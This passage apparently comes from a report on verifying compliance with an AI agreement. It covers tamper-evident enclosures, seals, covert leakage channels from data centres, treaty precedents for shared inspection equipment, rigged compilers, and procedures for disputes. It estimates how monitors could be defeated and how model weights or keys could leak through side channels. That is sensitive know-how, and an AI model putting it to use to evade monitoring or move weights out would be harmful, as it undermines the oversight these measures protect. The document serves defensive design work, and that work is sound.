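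Proofs may advance fastest because they have buyers outside arms control. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes proving which model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. An auditor could confirm that a company is serving the model it submitted for testing, and a developer could detect tampering by its own staff. The controllers and clusters have no obvious commercial market, so governments would probably have to pay for them.

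Three teams could run a useful first test without a treaty. Each would build a small cluster from different chips, and one team would secretly try to get a false verdict past the other two. Cankaya's draft leaves open several practical questions about such a test, including how to power the clusters safely and who should supply the device that feeds all three. That device sits in front of the splitters, so if someone rigged it, all three clusters could reach the same verdict about the wrong data. To catch this, each controller would have to check the data it received against the hashes from the tap.

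## Tamper-evident enclosures and seals

Taps, controllers and recomputation clusters will spend years in a building the prover owns. If the prover can open a case and change a board without anyone noticing, careful supervision of the factory will have been wasted. The prover also worries about having to keep a rival's closed box beside its servers.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper resistance makes interference slow or difficult, such as by burying a circuit in hard epoxy. Tamper evidence leaves a trace that an inspector can find, but does not prevent interference. With tamper response, sensors detect the intrusion and the device reacts immediately, usually by erasing its secret keys. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for devices that store cryptographic keys, describes an epoxy coating that resists attack. The coating would also show evidence of tampering, but nobody can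 inspect it inside the device's sealed case.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification if inspectors can visit and the parties don't have to stop misuse immediately. An enclosure that has to enforce limits on future use must also respond to tampering, because evidence alone won't deter a state that openly leaves the agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which tampering wipes the key that a chip uses to sign its reports. The design could optionally also blow many microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again.

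Tamper evidence seems a better choice than a self-destruct mechanism for an agreement between rivals. A rival could trigger self-destruction on purpose, and accidents would be expensive. If each of 200,000 chips averaged one false alarm every hundred years, the mechanism would destroy about five working chips a day.

### From factory to inspection

Suppose the verifier's hash processor sits in a steel case, with a strip of clear resin across the joint of the lid. The resin contains thousands of reflective flakes, like the glitter that can be used to identify individual taps. Nobody knows how to put that many flakes back in the same positions. Before delivery, the parties photograph the strip under several lights, because each flake shines only at certain angles and a flat printed copy would not reflect light in the same way. At a later visit, an inspector repeats the photographs and software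 counts how many flakes match. Dust and scratches prevent a perfect match, so the parties have to agree on a threshold low enough to tolerate wear and high enough to expose a careful repair.

Any of three parts of this procedure could be rigged, starting with the case. The maker could hide an opening or an antenna in the case before the flakes are recorded, and the flakes would still match the record when inspectors checked them later.

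If only the verifier holds the reference record, it could alter the record and accuse an honest prover of tampering. The verifier can rule this out by giving the prover a hash of the record on the day of the measurement. A trial reading with both sides present would show that the record was genuine to begin with. Keeping the record secret has limited value, since the prover can photograph the strip at any time. The verifier can still hide which spots and angles it will check, as inspectors do with the bubble sensor that Philippe and d'Errico designed for warheads.

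The most important part of a tamper-evident design is the device that checks for tampering. Each side can inspect a visible strip with its own camera, so neither has to trust the other's. In an electronic enclosure, the circuit that measures the wall is inside, and an outside inspector sees only what that circuit reports. The verifier then needs a chip it trusts inside every box, which brings back all the supply-chain problems that the enclosure was supposed to help with.

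### Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of sealing equipment in buildings it does not control. For decades its standard seal was a small metal cap in two halves that snap together over the ends of a wire. Technicians put random scratches on the inside and photographed them before issuing the seal. An inspector later cut the wire and took the cap back to headquarters in Vienna, where a laboratory compared the scratches with the photograph. The agency has been replacing this seal with one that inspectors can check on the spot.

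The COBRA seal, also passive, uses a loop of many thin plastic fibres. Closing the seal drives a blade through some of the fibres at random, and light sent through the rest produces a pattern of bright dots that the inspector photographs. The electronic EOSS seal sends pulses of light around a fibre loop and logs every opening and closing. It can show when someone opened a door, which no passive seal can do, but both sides then have to trust its chip, firmware and battery.

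The best-known test of seals is *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (1997), in which Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 94 passive and electronic seals made by companies and the US government, many of them used in critical applications. They found quick, cheap, low-tech ways to defeat all 94. A high price did not indicate good security. They also thought small, inexpensive changes to the seals, or to how people used them, would improve many of them dramatically.

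These results are almost thirty years old and don't cover the newer methods below, but they are still a reason not to trust a seal just because nobody has publicly broken it. The University of Cambridge's *TAMPER Laboratory* similarly warns that vendors' claims of tamper resistance for hardware in general have often proved unjustified, and that customers could hardly judge those claims because little information about attacks was public.

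### Meshes and unclonable covers

Devices that guard banks' cryptographic keys often sit in an envelope lined with fine conductive tracks. A circuit inside measures the tracks' resistance or their capacitance (the charge they hold at a given voltage). If a drill cuts or touches a track, the reading changes and the device erases its keys. The circuit has to run all the time, so it needs a battery.

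The highest level of FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic devices, covers enclosures of this type. Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at that level in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protection works.

A cover can protect a device without a battery if it uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), an object whose random manufacturing variations produce a measurable response that nobody, including the maker, can reproduce in a second object. The capacitances between the cover's tracks differ slightly from cover to cover. At start-up, a circuit measures them, corrects small errors and turns the result into a key that decrypts the device's software. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements change and the circuit produces the wrong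 key. An inspector can test the cover by sending a fresh random number for the device to sign with its key.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) describes how Vincent Immler, Johannes Obermaier and colleagues made such covers from ordinary flexible circuit board. They measured 115 covers and subjected the design to physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for protection comparable to the second-highest FIPS level, which is well short of what would be needed to resist a state's best laboratory.

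Petrie and Aarne point out further limits. Deriving the key can take seconds, whereas an active sensor reacts within milliseconds, so a cover that is checked only at start-up may miss a fast attack on a running device. The key is also present in the device's circuits while in use, so an attacker who can probe them can read it without cloning anything. If the key is meant to prevent the use of stolen AI chips, one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could unlock every chip of that type.

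### Radio measurement of a housing

Radio waves inside a metal box bounce off every surface, so the signal that reaches a receiver depends on everything in the box. A transmitter and a receiver can record this signal when the box is closed and detect later changes. Unlike a mesh, this method does not require lining every wall.

Paul Staat, Johannes Tobisch and colleagues tested radio-based tamper detection in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) with an automatic rig that pushed needles into a server case. Under ideal conditions, they detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick inserted 16 millimetres. Over ten days in a running server, where fans turn and temperatures change, they reliably detected a 1-millimetre-thick needle inserted 40 millimetres. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes. Plastic and glass generally disturb radio waves less, so an attacker would presumably prefer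 them.

Ten days is also too short to give a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a device gives no false alarms in ten days, its true rate could still be as high as one every three or four days, at 95% confidence. Even one false alarm per server per year would mean 68 a day in a data centre with 25,000 servers, and guards who investigate that many will soon stop taking them seriously.

The method also works for a whole room. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch and colleagues placed mirrors at random orientations in a room and measured how the room scattered radio waves. An inspector elsewhere could then verify that nobody had disturbed the contents. The team developed the method for parties that distrust each other and mentions data centres as a possible use, though it would suit a small locked room better than a hall where technicians work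 every day.

### A chip, a server, a rack or a room

A tamper-evident enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole building. Larger enclosures have to stay closed through more failures. The table uses a rate of about 96 failures a day among 200,000 chips, which Cankaya and colleagues took from Meta's records. Not every failure requires opening the enclosure.

| Enclosure | AI chips inside | Hardware failures a year |
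|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.2 |
| Server | 8 | 1.4 |
| Rack | 72 | 13 |
| Pod of eight racks | 576 | 101 |
| Large data centre | 100,000 | 17,500 |

An enclosure around a single chip can be fitted early in the supply chain, and an attacker who got through it would probably need a focused ion beam to alter the circuits. Heat makes such an enclosure difficult to design. NVIDIA's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must either be a very thin, heat-conducting layer under the cooling plate or contain the plate as well. Ideally, all data leaving the chip would also be encrypted, because the cables are outside the protected area. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-chip rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every link between its processors. However, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) warns that the threat models of commercial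 AI chips exclude physical attacks. A prover that owns the chips and keeps them in its own building can attack them physically for years.

A box around an eight-chip server has to let out almost 10 kilowatts of heat. Air cooling needs holes, and someone could push a tool through them. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a server-sized product with baffles behind the vents, switches under the lid and a holographic seal. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, which blocks any straight path, and say a radio sensor could monitor the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the box and pass its heat to outside water at the box's wall.

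Racks and pods are easier to enclose because the box does not have to fit a particular chip, and the fastest links stay inside. Harack and colleagues favour pods because their size suits the work that an agreement would regulate, such as a training step or an exchange with a user. They would also leave a gap of at least a few feet between a pod and other equipment. But a pod has about a hundred failures a year, and anyone who gets into it can reach 576 chips. With spare chips inside the box, inspectors would have to supervise fewer repairs. Spares work in NVIDIA's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, but less well in Google's grids, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

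At the scale of a room or building, cooling and power are no longer hard to accommodate, but people have to go in and out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes specially designed facilities that would protect AI models from advanced states, and judges that they could be built today with proven technology. These facilities would keep outsiders away from the owner's secrets, but an enclosure for verification also has to guard against the owner.

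Enclosures made specifically for AI hardware are still rare. Cankaya and colleagues mention Happel's 2026 work on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips as an alternative to monitoring the network.

### Leakage through walls, pipes and cables

Hardware in a closed enclosure can still communicate with the outside through hidden channels. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey also by Cankaya, collects measured speeds for these channels and proposes a defence against each.

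| Route | Speed | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 bits a second at close range, 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Steel sheets, radio noise and sensors |
| Sound in air | 800,000 bits a second over 0.7 m | Steel sheets, vents that do not face each other |
| Sound in metal | 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel | Gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Power cables | Several million bits a second | Filters and electrical noise |
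| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands of bits a second (estimate) | Grounding, a tank in which the water falls through air |

The radio result used only standard memory chips, but the fastest sound links needed special transmitters. Inspectors could look for these transmitters, which have no legitimate use in an AI server.

The proposal aims only to hold hidden traffic to a few kilobits a second, using a basic formula from information theory:

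C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum number of bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. With a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise to keep C below 1 kilobit per second. The verifier can achieve this by weakening the signal with walls and filters, adding noise, or both.

One millimetre of steel absorbs radio waves at memory-chip frequencies so completely that significant leaks can occur only through openings in the walls. MIRI would route cables, pipes and air through channels with at least two right-angle bends. Signals on power cables are harder to block, because a filter has to let the 50- or 60-hertz supply through, and the filters on sale also pass other frequencies up to several kilohertz. In a 10-kilohertz range, a signal 100 times stronger than the noise could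 carry about 66,000 bits a second on one cable, or over 4 million across a pod's 64 cables. Adding noise that the prover can't predict should reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable.

The verifier's sensors can still detect a cheater despite the noise. The verifier knows what noise it is producing, so a sensor can subtract it and measure what remains, or the transmitter can pause briefly at unpredictable times. The survey suggests guarding against tunnelling with a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if anyone drilled through it.

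MIRI estimates that parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. The design comes from a three-week research project, and MIRI expects states would want to build a prototype and attack it before trusting the design.

The limit of a few kilobits a second may also be too high. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take over three years through one channel. But a data centre with 200,000 chips has about 350 pods, and if all of them leaked at that rate without interfering with one another, the same model could get out in under four days. The building's outer wall would have to block most of this leakage, though so many transmitters would also be harder to hide. Even a single pod could send 150 to 300 tokens a second, which is too little to serve many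 customers but enough for a small team to use a forbidden model.

The defences themselves could help a verifier spy on the prover. Sensitive radio receivers and microphones next to the prover's servers could be used to eavesdrop, and a noise transmitter could carry a hidden message. Cankaya would let these sensors send only an alarm, and have both sides check that they behave as specified. The prover should control the alarm's wiring and count the alarms, since each one reveals at least one bit of information.

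### Stricter limits for the recomputation room

A leak between the monitored cluster and the prover matters only if it carries enough data to make undeclared work worthwhile. In the recomputation room, even a small leak could matter, because a rigged machine that the verifier chose could search the prover's weights, customer data and training data for the most valuable item and transmit only that.

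Steel walls barely weaken slowly changing magnetic fields, and researchers have used such fields to send 40 bits a second out of a shielded cage over 1.5 metres. MIRI leaves such channels out of its defences for the cluster because they transmit data so slowly. But the same channel could send a 256-bit encryption key out of the recomputation room in about six seconds.

Cutting a leak from 1 kilobit a second to one bit a day requires making the signal about 86 million times weaker relative to the noise. No one could afford that for a whole data centre, but the room might hold only three racks. Thiergart and colleagues describe suitable rules for a secure area: unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing, no windows, no wireless devices, and a power supply that hides changes in consumption. They also require shielded racks that meet an American intelligence specification, NSA 94-106. MIRI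 reports that some existing enclosures of this type weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz, but doubts that racks with strong airflow, thick power cables and many fibres could easily match them.

The recomputation machines don't have to run all the time, so they could, for example, run on batteries during a check, with the mains disconnected, and recharge only after wiping their memory. Putting a room in every data centre keeps the prover's data on site but creates more places that could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but encrypted copies of the data would have to be sent to them. Cankaya prefers to keep the data on site but leaves the choice open.

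### Seals, guards and cameras

Cankaya thinks seals and unclonable covers cannot replace physical monitoring when the adversary is a state, and perhaps never will. Nobody knows everything a rival's laboratories can do, and a state can practise on copies of an enclosure until it can tamper with one without leaving a trace. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check seals only occasionally. Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about enclosures, but they also think states can probably defeat the best ones available today. They do not know how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each additional device.

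Guards also make enclosures more useful. Thiergart and colleagues adopt rules that require guards to reach a secure area within 5 minutes of an alarm if secret material is out in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. A case that takes an hour to open without leaving traces gives good protection when guards arrive in 5 minutes, but almost none when inspectors come twice a year.

Harack and colleagues see less need for a permanent foreign presence. Between inspections, they would rely on tamper-evident hardware and overlapping automatic sensors, including cameras, radar, microphones and accelerometers. A cheat would have to deceive all the sensors at once. They argue that most tamper-evident features have no effect on the prover's security. That is true of a strip of resin but less clearly true of a microphone, and they acknowledge that sound is a possible route for a breach.

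Harack and colleagues describe a military data centre in a shipping container, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved it to a secret location. Foreign guards would reveal the location, so the verifier would rely on the container's own sensors. If the container lost contact for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to return it for inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and warn that AI chips fail so often that losing contact with one is poor evidence of tampering.

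Both proposals include cameras, so much of the disagreement is about people. A camera is itself an electronic device that someone could rig, so the IAEA keeps its own in sealed housings. Guards can be bribed or recruited, so Cankaya would use teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another.

How much protection each enclosure needs seems to depend mainly on how many a cheat has to open. Petrie and Aarne argue that even imperfect seals make it hard to tamper with much of a data centre unnoticed. If a state has a 90% chance of opening one server without a trace and each attempt is independent, its chance of doing so with 50 servers is about 0.5%. A method perfected on copies might work every time, but random laboratory tests of the seals would give the verifier a chance to discover it. Seals, automatic sensors and occasional inspectors may therefore be enough for thousands of ordinary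 server enclosures. Taps and recomputation rooms justify the cost of guards because there are few of them and a cheat needs to succeed only once. A single tap can cover several thousand chips, and a recomputation room holds the prover's most valuable secrets.

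## Delivery, installation, repair and disputes

After the laboratories have taken apart 50 of the 500 taps, the other 450 must reach the data centres unchanged. Suppose the verifier made tap 137 to hash traffic in the prover's building. If someone swaps it for a lookalike on the way, the laboratory results no longer apply to the device in the rack. The parties therefore need a chain of custody, a record of who held each device from manufacture to disposal.

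Cankaya accepts that a full design must secure every stage of a device's life, but the 2026 draft starts with taps that are already running. The table adapts practices from arms-control treaties and nuclear safeguards to tap 137.

| Stage | Who is present | What they record | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing at the factory | Factory staff, observers from both sides | Tap number, photograph of its glitter mark, both sides' seals | A swap after the random draw |
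| Transport | Prover's drivers, verifier's escorts at each transfer | Times, places, condition of the seals | A swap or alteration on the road |
| Storage | One keyholder from each side | Every entry to the room | Private work on the tap |
| Entry to the site | Prover's examiners, verifier's engineers | Contents, checked against a list sent in advance | An undeclared device |
| Installation | Verifier's engineers, prover's technicians | Cable map, photographs, test results | A bypass cable or an extra splitter |
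| Firmware update | One officer from each side | Hash of the code, two signatures, version number | Code that only one side approved |
| Repair or replacement | One technician from each side | Old and new tap numbers, length of the outage | A breakdown used as cover for a swap |
| Destruction | Inspectors from both sides | Tap number, wiping test, weight of the remains | Reuse of a genuine case, recovery of data |

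### A verifier's device in the prover's building

The verifier controls tap 137 in its own factory, but the prover controls the building where the tap will operate, including the electricity, cables and night staff. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the adversary that the IAEA assumes when it shares equipment with a state. This adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and has full access to everything outside the enclosure. It can probably get a copy to practise on, and it can make an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages. A supplier can also guess where a device is going, because few customers order inspection equipment.

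The prover will also know when the tap breaks down, because it receives a copy of the hashes and would notice at once if they stopped. Tolk and Zendel warn that an operator who shares a device's data can see it fail and take advantage. A spare tap should therefore take over automatically, or the link should shut down until both sides arrive. Otherwise the prover could cause a breakdown and send whatever it liked while the tap was down.

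### How treaties admitted a rival's equipment

START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let each side bring monitoring equipment into the other's country. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*, the inspecting side sent an inventory of the cargo's weight, size and contents at least ten days before its plane arrived. The host checked every container against the inventory, and the inspectors could use the equipment only after both sides had signed a joint inventory. Until then, the cargo stayed in a store that neither side could enter alone. If the host examined it at an airport, both sides sealed it again for the journey and checked the seals together on arrival.

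The inspectors could watch the cargo whenever it moved between vehicles, and inside a vehicle during an unexpected delay. They relied on seals for the rest of the journey. Escorts should probably travel with a tap, since seals alone are weak protection against a state.

The host could impound any item that it believed could do something unrelated to monitoring, even if the inspectors disagreed. Both sides then recorded their views in a joint document and could take the dispute to a commission. This rule is too broad for modern electronics. Almost any programmable chip can do something besides monitoring, so a prover could use the rule to reject every tap. An AI agreement would need narrower grounds for impounding an item, such as a component that is not on the parts list.

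The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 15 to the Inspection Protocol* set out a separate procedure for radiation detectors. The inspecting side gave the host one sample of each model, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse it. The host could partly dismantle later sets, but only without damaging them and with the inspecting side present. The inspecting side could then test them again. This largely avoids the nuclear laboratories' argument over who gets the last private inspection, because nobody examines a working set in private. The procedure suited simple neutron counters, but an examination that leaves the device intact would miss a trojan inside a tap's chips.

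The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Under its *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (1989), the inspecting side brought three detectors and the host chose one to buy. If one of the three had been rigged, a host choosing at random would have had a one-in-three chance of picking it.

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* also covered equipment that the host supplied, such as the satellite-navigation receivers that confirmed a missile silo's location. Each side chose one reference point for testing the receivers. After the test, the inspectors sealed the receivers in a case, which the host's escort kept until the group reached the silo. If the inspectors found the seal broken, they noted it in their report and continued the inspection. This leniency was acceptable because the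 receivers only confirmed a location, but if a data centre kept running after someone had opened its tap, the parties would have no reliable record of the traffic.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty also produced the clearest example of what can go wrong after a device arrives. American inspectors lived at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, which could still make the SS-25 missile but not the banned SS-20. To tell the two missiles apart, the Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a railway wagon. Soviet officials had to approve its documents, equipment and operating procedures before anyone could use it.

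In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviet side disagreed, objecting to storing images on magnetic tape and to the operating and safety procedures. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried that X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that an image might reveal design details.

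On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to have it scanned. The wagon sat in an inspection building, watched by both sides, until 9 March, when the Soviets opened the missile's canister so that the Americans could look inside. The wagon then left without a scan, and two more followed that day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the site and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. Scanning began before the end of the month.

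At Votkinsk, both sides had accepted the scanner in principle but disagreed about when it was ready for use. An AI agreement should therefore specify which tests a tap must pass before it enters service, and what the inspectors may do until then. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ask to look inside the canister, which was a reasonable substitute for the scan. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a fibre whether its traffic is permitted, so the best substitute would probably be to keep the link switched off until the tap passes. That would give the prover a strong reason to settle disputes quickly, but it would also let the verifier cause expensive delays by rejecting a good installation.

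### Installing and powering the tap

Cankaya leaves open how taps should be installed, but the INF memorandum offers a starting point. It required inspectors to give the host their drawings and manuals before each piece of work, and it allowed the host to watch the installation and testing.

For tap 137, both teams could compare the rack with the agreed drawing and photograph every cable. They could then send pulses of light down each fibre and time the reflections. This is a standard way of locating joints and should help reveal a splitter missing from the drawing. For the final test, they could use the shared coin flip to generate random traffic, calculate its hashes on their own computers and compare these with the tap's output. A match would show that the tap is on the right link and hashes ordinary data correctly, but it would not rule out a trojan that waits for a trigger.

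Whichever side supplies the power could misuse it. A battery and filter inside the enclosure, built to a design that both sides have examined, would protect the tap from sudden changes in voltage. But the prover could still cut the supply, and somebody would have to replace the battery every few years.

The other end of the hash link is also undefined. Cankaya suggests that a representative of the verifier might sit in or near the prover's facility, and that the taps could sign a running summary of all the hashes they have sent. The verifier would then notice if the prover dropped a hash before it arrived.

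### Equipment shared with the IAEA

The IAEA has rules for maintaining equipment that it shares with a state or a plant operator. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, explain that everyone who shares a device, including the operator, the state's regulator and any regional inspectorate, must join the same arrangement. An independent team also looks for weaknesses. According to Tolk and Zendel, the equipment stays under IAEA or common seals, and the partner can reach it only when the IAEA is present. The IAEA approves and installs every software patch. Partners often respond, "Why don't you trust us?", but the access they want would also let them alter the data.

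One of the devices Finch and colleagues describe closely resembles a network tap. It splits the signal from an operator's instrument and sends inspectors an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy. It was tested at Springfields, a nuclear site in the United Kingdom. Engineers install the device as close to the sensor as possible, because authentication cannot reveal a change made before the data reached it. For the same reason, a network tap's splitter should sit close to the servers, with as little of the prover's equipment as possible in between.

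The IAEA gives more freedom to Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. *Safeguards in the European Union* (Thorstensen and Chitumbo, 1995) describes a partnership under which Euratom may install and remove sealed surveillance units at some reactors. An attached device shows where this happened. The two inspectorates review the recordings together, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. The IAEA's inspection work in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, partly because two large plants closed.

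Two rivals could adopt the common seals and the joint reviews, but not the rule on patches, because a prover would be unlikely to let the verifier alone choose the code on a device that reads the prover's traffic.

### Software that both sides can rebuild

Requiring both sides to sign every update helps only if each side knows that the file it signs matches the source code its engineers have read. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, often produces slightly different files on different computers because its output can depend on the date, folder names or the order in which it reads the files. Developers can remove these differences to get a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file on any computer.

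American and Chinese engineers can then each build the new firmware in their own countries, compare hashes, and sign the hash if it matches. The device checks both signatures and checks that the version number is higher than the current one. Without the version check, someone could reinstall an old release that both sides had signed before they discovered a flaw in it. The keys the device uses to check the signatures need the same protection as the firmware, because a prover that could replace the verifier's key with one of its own could provide both signatures itself.

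Updates should be rare for taps, which Cankaya would build without any software if possible, and much more frequent for the recomputation clusters.

### When the compiler itself is rigged

A reproducible build offers no protection if both sides use the same rigged compiler, because they will get the same rigged file. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how such a compiler could escape notice. It adds a backdoor when it compiles a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords. It also copies its own malicious code into each new version of the compiler that it builds. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and new versions will still contain it.

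The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the parties want to use compiler A, whose developers used A itself to compile its source code. The parties don't trust the resulting program, so they bring in an unrelated compiler, B.

1. They use B to translate A's source code. The result, A1, has different machine code from A because B translates in its own way, but it should behave exactly as A's source code specifies.
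2. They use A1 to translate A's source code again, which gives A2.
3. They compare A2 with the original A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden backdoor, A and A1 behave identically, so they produce the same file from the same source. If A has one, A2 will lack it and the files will differ. The check fails only if someone has rigged B, or the computer it runs on, to reproduce A's backdoor. Each side can choose its own B and run it on a domestically made computer, so neither has to trust the other's tools.

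Wheeler's 2009 dissertation formally proves the method and applies it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to check that code for backdoors. The parties also need access to the source code, and many makers of field-programmable chips do not publish it for the tools that produce their configuration files.

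### Repairs, spares and disposal

A failed tap should be replaced with a sealed spare, not repaired in the rack, because a repair gives the engineer an excuse to change almost anything in it. If 2% of the 400 installed taps fail each year, the parties will need eight spares to replace them. The yearly laboratory test of a random tenth would use another 40, so a stock of 50 spares would last just over a year.

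Inspectors monitored Votkinsk for nearly 13 years, from July 1988 until 31 May 2001, the end date given in a joint statement published by International Information Programs, a US government information service. An AI agreement that lasted as long would need more than 600 spares. The parties would have to order them all at the start or repeat the factory observation and the draw for each new batch.

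START required the inspecting side to take a broken detector home and explain the fault. A prover may refuse to let a tap or recomputation machine leave, however, because it has handled secret data. Cankaya describes a way to check that a machine has been wiped. The parties fill its memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it back. If the machine answers correctly and cannot fetch the answers from another machine, it has no room left for the old data. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. Drives also have spare capacity that ordinary commands cannot reach, so it seems safer to shred them. The parties should keep any device involved in a dispute until the dispute is settled, because wiping or shredding it would destroy the evidence.

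### A budget for faults

Cankaya cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against treating every mismatch between devices as cheating. Under the draft, the parties would test the system beforehand to learn how often it raises false alarms, which would help them set the limit on faults.

Suppose the recomputation clusters run 3,200 checks a day, or about 1.17 million a year, and tests show that sound equipment produces an average of ten faults a year. If the faults are independent, a limit of 18 faults a year would give a false alarm in fewer than one year in a hundred. But in a year with ten accidental faults, a rigged verifier cluster could add eight deliberate ones without exceeding the limit.

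Eight deliberate faults could leak about 130 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key, compared with eight bits at the draft's figure of one bit per fault. The verifier issued the challenges, so it sees which ones went unanswered, and the choice of which checks fail can therefore carry information. There are about 2^146 ways to choose eight checks out of 1.17 million, which gives about 146 bits. Possible confusion with the ten genuine faults reduces this to about 130.

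The parties can greatly reduce this leak by telling the verifier only once a week whether every check passed. If eight weeks out of 52 fail, the pattern of failures can carry less than 30 bits a year. The clusters could also repeat a failed check before reporting it, so that a brief memory error never reaches the verifier. Weekly reporting does mean that the verifier learns of real violations up to a week later.

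The limit does much less to catch a dishonest prover. If cheating adds five mismatches to the usual ten, the total will exceed 18 in only about 18% of years. The parties therefore have to explain each mismatch, even when the total is within the limit.

### From a retest to a joint laboratory

Cankaya leaves "investigation" undefined, partly because its meaning is a political question. Suppose the verifier's cluster reruns an answer and gets a different result from the one the prover recorded. The parties could take the following steps, moving to the next only if the mismatch remains unexplained.

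1. **Hold the result.** Nothing leaves the recomputation room. Both sides sign a record of the time, the hash of the disputed data and the numbers of the devices involved.
2. **Run the check again.** New START had a similar rule for detectors. If two background readings differed by more than 30% of their average, inspectors took a third, and they rejected the detector if that was also too far from the nearest earlier reading. A recomputation that repeats exactly needs no such tolerance. If all the clusters now match, the parties log a passing fault.
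3. **Use spare machines.** If sealed spares reproduce the recorded answer, the original machine is probably at fault. If they don't, the problem is more likely to be in the prover's record.
4. **Let the prover correct its record.** It may have declared the wrong software version or batch size. The correction counts as an honest mistake only if it reproduces the recorded answer exactly, and the agreement should limit the number of attempts.
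5. **Examine the suspect device together.** It travels under both sides' seals to a laboratory in the prover's country, where experts from both sides compare it with untouched spares from the same batch. They remove the drives and cut the power first, so that the working memory loses its contents.
6. **Send both findings to a joint commission.** If the experts disagree, each side records its view, as under START.

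Some cases will probably end without a clear finding of error or malice, since a good trojan may leave no more trace than a cosmic ray. The Moscow Times reports that after Votkinsk the Americans recorded an "ambiguity" instead of a violation, which left room for a technical settlement. An AI agreement could include a similar category, with automatic consequences. For example, each unexplained mismatch could double the number of checks on the same group of servers for the next six months. The extra checks would be a small burden on an honest prover and would make it riskier for a dishonest one to try again.
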